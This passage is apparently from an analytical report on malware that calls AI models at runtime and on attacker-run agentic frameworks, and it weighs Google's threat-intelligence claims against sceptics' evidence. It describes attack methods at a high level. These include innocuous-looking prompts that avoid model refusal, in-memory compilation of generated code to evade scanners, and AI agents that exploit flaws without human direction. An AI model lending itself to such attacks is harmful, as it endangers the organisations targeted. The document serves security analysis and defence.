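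Most of this would also help against the programs GTIG described, since the break-in that followed QUIETVAULT's theft depended on a stolen token and excessive permissions. So a report about AI malware can be a reason to fix basic security problems. Gee's worry makes more sense for companies that respond by buying something else, but he gave no evidence of how often this happens. Scholes describes one case where executives justified security spending with a research paper, later withdrawn, that falsely called WannaCry AI-powered.

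Hutchins made the fuller argument on his own site in September 2026, in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. He thought most attackers were still not adopting generative AI, and that vendors were selling AI defences to companies that had neglected simpler measures such as restricting administrator accounts and dividing up their networks. He cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that the average time intruders took to get from the first compromised machine to another was down to 29 minutes in 2025. That time had been falling since before ChatGPT came out, so he saw little evidence that AI was responsible.

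flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with Hutchins about the basics but accuses him of picking his numbers. He accepted CrowdStrike's 29 minutes and rejected its figure of an 89 per cent rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers, though both came from the same company's data. The criticism is fair up to a point. But Hutchins's main complaint was that the 89 per cent figure doesn't show AI to be the cause of the faster break-ins, and that would be true even if the figure were exact.

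Hutchins also relied on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and Hutchins put the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough to hire several human hackers. The test supports his argument less than he claimed, because the model's success rate was still rising with its budget when the test ended, and because the test involved an AI conducting an attack rather than malware requesting a few commands from a model.

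In the same essay, Hutchins called the security industry "desperate to capitalize on the idea of AI-cyberattacks". He said researchers had often told him they disagreed with conclusions that marketing staff had added to their work. Marketing influence could explain why GTIG's executive summary is bolder than the rest of its report, but so could an attempt to be brief. Hutchins did not name Google, and his example of hype was the coverage of PROMPTLOCK.

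## What later evidence shows on the disputed points

By November 2026, researchers had published more evidence on how often attackers use malware that calls an AI model, whether the call helps them, and whether the 2025 programs began a trend. Much of this evidence, including the evidence that favours the sceptics, comes from companies that sell security products.

### How common such malware is

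The critics' best evidence is a count Unit 42 published in August 2026. Unit 42 collected 405 AI-linked files from VirusTotal, published research and its parent company's malware-testing service. It searched for them in records from customers' computers and found only 12, all of which had triggered an alert from its software. Unit 42 concluded that AI malware consists overwhelmingly of proofs of concept, tests of security products and researchers' uploads.

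| Found on customers' computers | Files | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Developers probably had an LLM's help |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster, hidden in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Attackers used AI tools to write delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys, an information stealer | 1 | Arrived through an AI-enabled infection chain |
| Fake component of an antivirus product | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-branded bait |

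(The file list gives eight for FunkSec, although Unit 42's text counts seven variants.)

None of these is one of GTIG's five programs, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of them as contacting an LLM while it runs. The study therefore reports no just-in-time malware on customers' machines, but it had little chance of finding any, because its records from those machines stop in June 2025, before the attack on Nx and the PROMPTSTEAL emails that CERT-UA investigated.

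Some of the 405 files are probably newer than the records. Unit 42 mentions LLM-powered ransomware with a ransom address in Bitcoin's first block. This sounds like PROMPTLOCK, which Unit 42 could hardly have found in the records, because they end two months before ESET announced it. Unit 42 therefore goes too far in saying that about 97 per cent of the samples exist only in test environments and on VirusTotal.

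The search could also miss altered copies. Unit 42 looked for each file by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single byte produces a different hash. Malware that rewrites itself would be especially hard to find this way.

However, Unit 42 defined AI malware so broadly that it included cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their file names. The most widespread file in the study, Recipe Lister, reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but AI was only part of its disguise.

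Unit 42 started from files that somebody had already identified as suspicious, so its perfect detection rate can't show how much malware its software missed. Unit 42's parent company also sells that software and recommends it in the same article. Even so, the Recipe Lister case supports the critics' point about behavioural detection. The file carried what looked like a valid developer's signature, so static detection didn't flag it at first, but other checks caught it and no copy ran successfully on a protected machine.

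Later evidence consists mainly of individual discoveries of malware that calls a model. In September 2026, Cisco Talos, the research team of the network equipment company Cisco, released a toolkit for finding more of it. The toolkit searches descriptions of files for traces such as prompts and the web addresses of AI providers (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). This can show what people are building, but not how many computers are infected. Such malware still looks rare in real attacks, although Unit 42's figure is weak evidence for the period since GTIG's announcement.

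### Whether calling a model helps the attacker

HONESTCUE uses Gemini to hide part of an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw it in September 2025 and described it in February 2026. The program sends Gemini a fixed request for C# code that downloads and starts another piece of malware. It then uses a legitimate component of Microsoft's .NET software to compile Gemini's answer in memory and run it. The downloading code is never saved to disk, so a scanner that checks files can't examine it.

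The request also looks harmless, so a model would have little reason to refuse it. Many ordinary programs download a file and open it, and GTIG thought the prompt was unlikely to seem malicious to a reader who didn't know about the surrounding malware.

This gives the attacker concealment but, as with PROMPTSTEAL's commands, no new ability. The malware that HONESTCUE finally fetches may still be easy to detect. One of the requests GTIG published is for code that saves the malware as a temporary file, though another is for code that keeps it in memory as well.

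Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) named no victims and could not link HONESTCUE to a known group. A single VirusTotal user had uploaded many slightly different samples, so GTIG suspected one person or a small team at the proof-of-concept stage. GTIG seems to confuse HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX in its May 2026 report. It describes HONESTCUE as requesting obfuscation techniques from Gemini to modify itself, but a table in the same report distinguishes the two methods.

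PROMPTSPY has a better reason to use a model than PROMPTSTEAL, whose requests are fixed. It is an Android backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a phone, and ESET announced its discovery in February 2026. Buttons and menus are in different places on different phones, so malware that taps a fixed spot on the screen may work on one phone and fail on another. PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen. Gemini returns an action and a position, and the malware performs the tap or swipe.

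ESET found that PROMPTSPY uses this method to pin itself in the list of recent apps, which makes it harder for the user or the phone to close. ESET's Lukáš Štefanko told Computer Weekly that AI played only a minor role in how the program runs but could let attackers reach many more kinds of phone.

GTIG inferred from PROMPTSPY's design that its developers had planned wider uses. The instruction telling Gemini what to achieve comes from a separate part of the program, so the attackers could give Gemini other goals. GTIG didn't report seeing any of those uses in an attack. Several of PROMPTSPY's more damaging features, such as recording the victim's PIN or unlock pattern, apparently need no AI. The malware also places an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button to block the victim's taps.

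GTIG also found that the operators can replace the Gemini API key from their own server. TechRadar, citing ESET's research, had reported that the prompt and AI configuration could not be changed while the program ran. Both accounts may be right about the basic prompt, but GTIG's is more specific about the keys. If GTIG is correct, Sancho's argument about dependence on an outside model is weaker here than for PROMPTSTEAL, because the attackers can send a new key if Google cancels the old one. They still need Gemini to respond and a working connection to the phone.

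PROMPTSPY has no confirmed victims either. According to Help Net Security's *PromptSpy*, ESET thought the campaign was aimed mainly at people in Argentina, but its security products had not recorded the malware on customers' devices, so it might be a proof of concept. GTIG named no victims and said it had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play. GTIG nevertheless used the program as its main example of malware moving towards "autonomous attack orchestration", a description supported more by the program's design than by any record of attacks.

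Some malware contacts a model and gets nothing useful from it. In an earlier 2026 study, Unit 42 examined three nearly identical information stealers and called their use of AI "AI Theater". The programs queried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for evasion techniques. According to daily.dev's summary, the programs logged the names of the suggested techniques but never used them. This closely fits Hutchins's complaint about "AI slop malware". It also shows why an AI provider's address in a file is poor evidence that AI helps the malware work.

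SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) also describes a dropper that did use its model's answers. Before installing anything, the dropper asked an LLM to judge whether the computer was safe to attack. Malware authors have long written fixed checks to avoid researchers' test machines. An LLM might judge an unfamiliar machine better than those checks do, but this one example doesn't establish that.

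Cisco Talos later found two programs with more ambitious designs. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets without a person directing it. It can prompt up to four commercial models, including Gemini and DeepSeek, to choose its next action from a limited set, and it takes the action with the most votes. This would let an attack continue unattended, and the attacker would not need to run a server to issue commands.

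Talos worked this out by reading the code. The public version contained dummy API keys, so Talos never saw the whole system run, and it had no confirmation that anyone had used it in an attack. But it linked the developer to posts about card fraud on criminal forums, so the system is less likely to be an academic experiment like PROMPTLOCK.

There is better evidence that the second program, NIK C2, has been used. Raghuprasad (*NIK C2*, 2026) reports that Talos found an active server for it and judged with moderate confidence that it was more than a proof of concept. A human operator can instruct the malware on a victim's computer to send stolen data to an OpenAI model for analysis. Raghuprasad argues that this removes the delay of processing the data elsewhere.

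The attackers could instead copy the data to their own computer and ask a model about it there. The delay would probably be short, and the victim's network would show no unexplained traffic to OpenAI. The active server is evidence that somebody was operating NIK C2, but it doesn't show how many people they had attacked or whether the AI feature had helped.

Calling a model is most useful when the right action depends on what the malware finds, as with the screens PROMPTSPY encounters. When the model only writes code that the attacker could have written beforehand, the main benefit is hiding that code. Neither HONESTCUE nor PROMPTSPY has a public record of attacks that would show whether these benefits outweigh the extra ways the malware can fail when it relies on a model.

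### Whether November 2025 was an early sign of a trend

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said malware that uses an LLM while it runs was a step towards "more autonomous and adaptive malware", and expected to see more of it. In its next report, in February 2026, the group said it had not seen state-backed hackers or propaganda groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It described HONESTCUE and similar programs as early indicators and expected the testing to increase.

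By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a transition to the "industrial-scale application of generative models". Much of the evidence concerned attackers' use of AI before an attack. The North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws).

GTIG also reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not had a chance to fix. This one let attackers get past two-factor authentication in a web-based administration tool if they already had a valid password. GTIG had high confidence that a model had been involved because the exploit was written in a textbook style and included an invented severity score. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but GTIG may have stopped them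 by finding it first.

The malware that GTIG's May report tied to real operations was also AI-assisted. Suspected Russian attackers used CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against Ukrainian organisations. Both programs contain harmless-looking filler code that an LLM wrote to disguise the malicious parts. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. GTIG did not describe either program as contacting a model during an attack.

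The same report described attackers using agentic frameworks, software in which an LLM plans and carries out a series of steps with other tools. Attackers run these frameworks on their own computers or on servers they control. A suspected Chinese group had used two, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. In February, GTIG had mostly described attackers' interest in such agents.

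The two reports that followed focused on agentic frameworks. According to CyberInsider, the September report from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud account and used AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. The agents scanned for targets, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without constant human direction, and the operation collected thousands of other organisations' credentials. GTIG said the operation used existing techniques with a new level of speed and independence.

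SecurityBrief US quotes GTIG describing one operation as a transition from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". In that account, attackers were moving away from programs that run on each victim's computer, as PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX do. GTIG still had not seen attackers use an AI system to find and exploit a zero-day from start to finish without human help.

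On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that several attackers had used publicly available frameworks made for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. The frameworks could find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on the target's responses.

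The threshold was that GTIG had, for the first time, seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a human in the loop. Its evidence was an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent. When the makers of a popular web application released a fix, exploit_agent compared the old and new code to find the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it. This doesn't contradict September's finding about zero-days, since exploit_agent started from flaws that already had a fix. It could still harm anyone slow to update.

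A note on the server described exploit_agent as a pilot, so the operator may still have been testing it. The server contained stolen data, but also ordinary tools for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites. The data alone therefore doesn't show how many of the break-ins exploit_agent carried out.

GTIG said that intrusions still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and that the frameworks gave up stealth for speed. The company's public announcement, GTIG's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), was bolder. It included the line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted Google's own AI defence product.

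Other organisations also saw the growth. Markovic reports that on 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, one of the frameworks, since at least August against sectors including finance, government, healthcare and energy. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reported that at least three groups had misused another framework, Cairn, which is unrelated to the Talos toolkit of the same name. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) also describes break-ins that used Cairn. Unit 42 had been sceptical about AI malware in August, so its finding is useful support for GTIG on this point.

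GTIG's forecast of growth was right about experiments. PROMPTSPY, CLOSEDQUORUM and NIK C2 all became public within a year, and two of them give a model more control than PROMPTSTEAL does. HONESTCUE is weaker evidence of growth because GTIG had already seen it two months before making the forecast. If GTIG meant that such malware would become common in real attacks, the public evidence doesn't yet support the forecast. NIK C2 is the best new candidate for use in a real attack, but the evidence is an active server rather than a documented victim.

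GTIG's forecast was more successful if it meant that attackers would let AI act during an attack. That did become much more common, but the largest documented growth was in frameworks that attackers run on their own systems, which Wüest had predicted more accurately. This setup lets attackers change models or retry a failed step without exposing an API key in a file on the victim's computer. PROMPTFLUX was an early sign that attackers wanted to automate more of their work, but most of them chose a different method.
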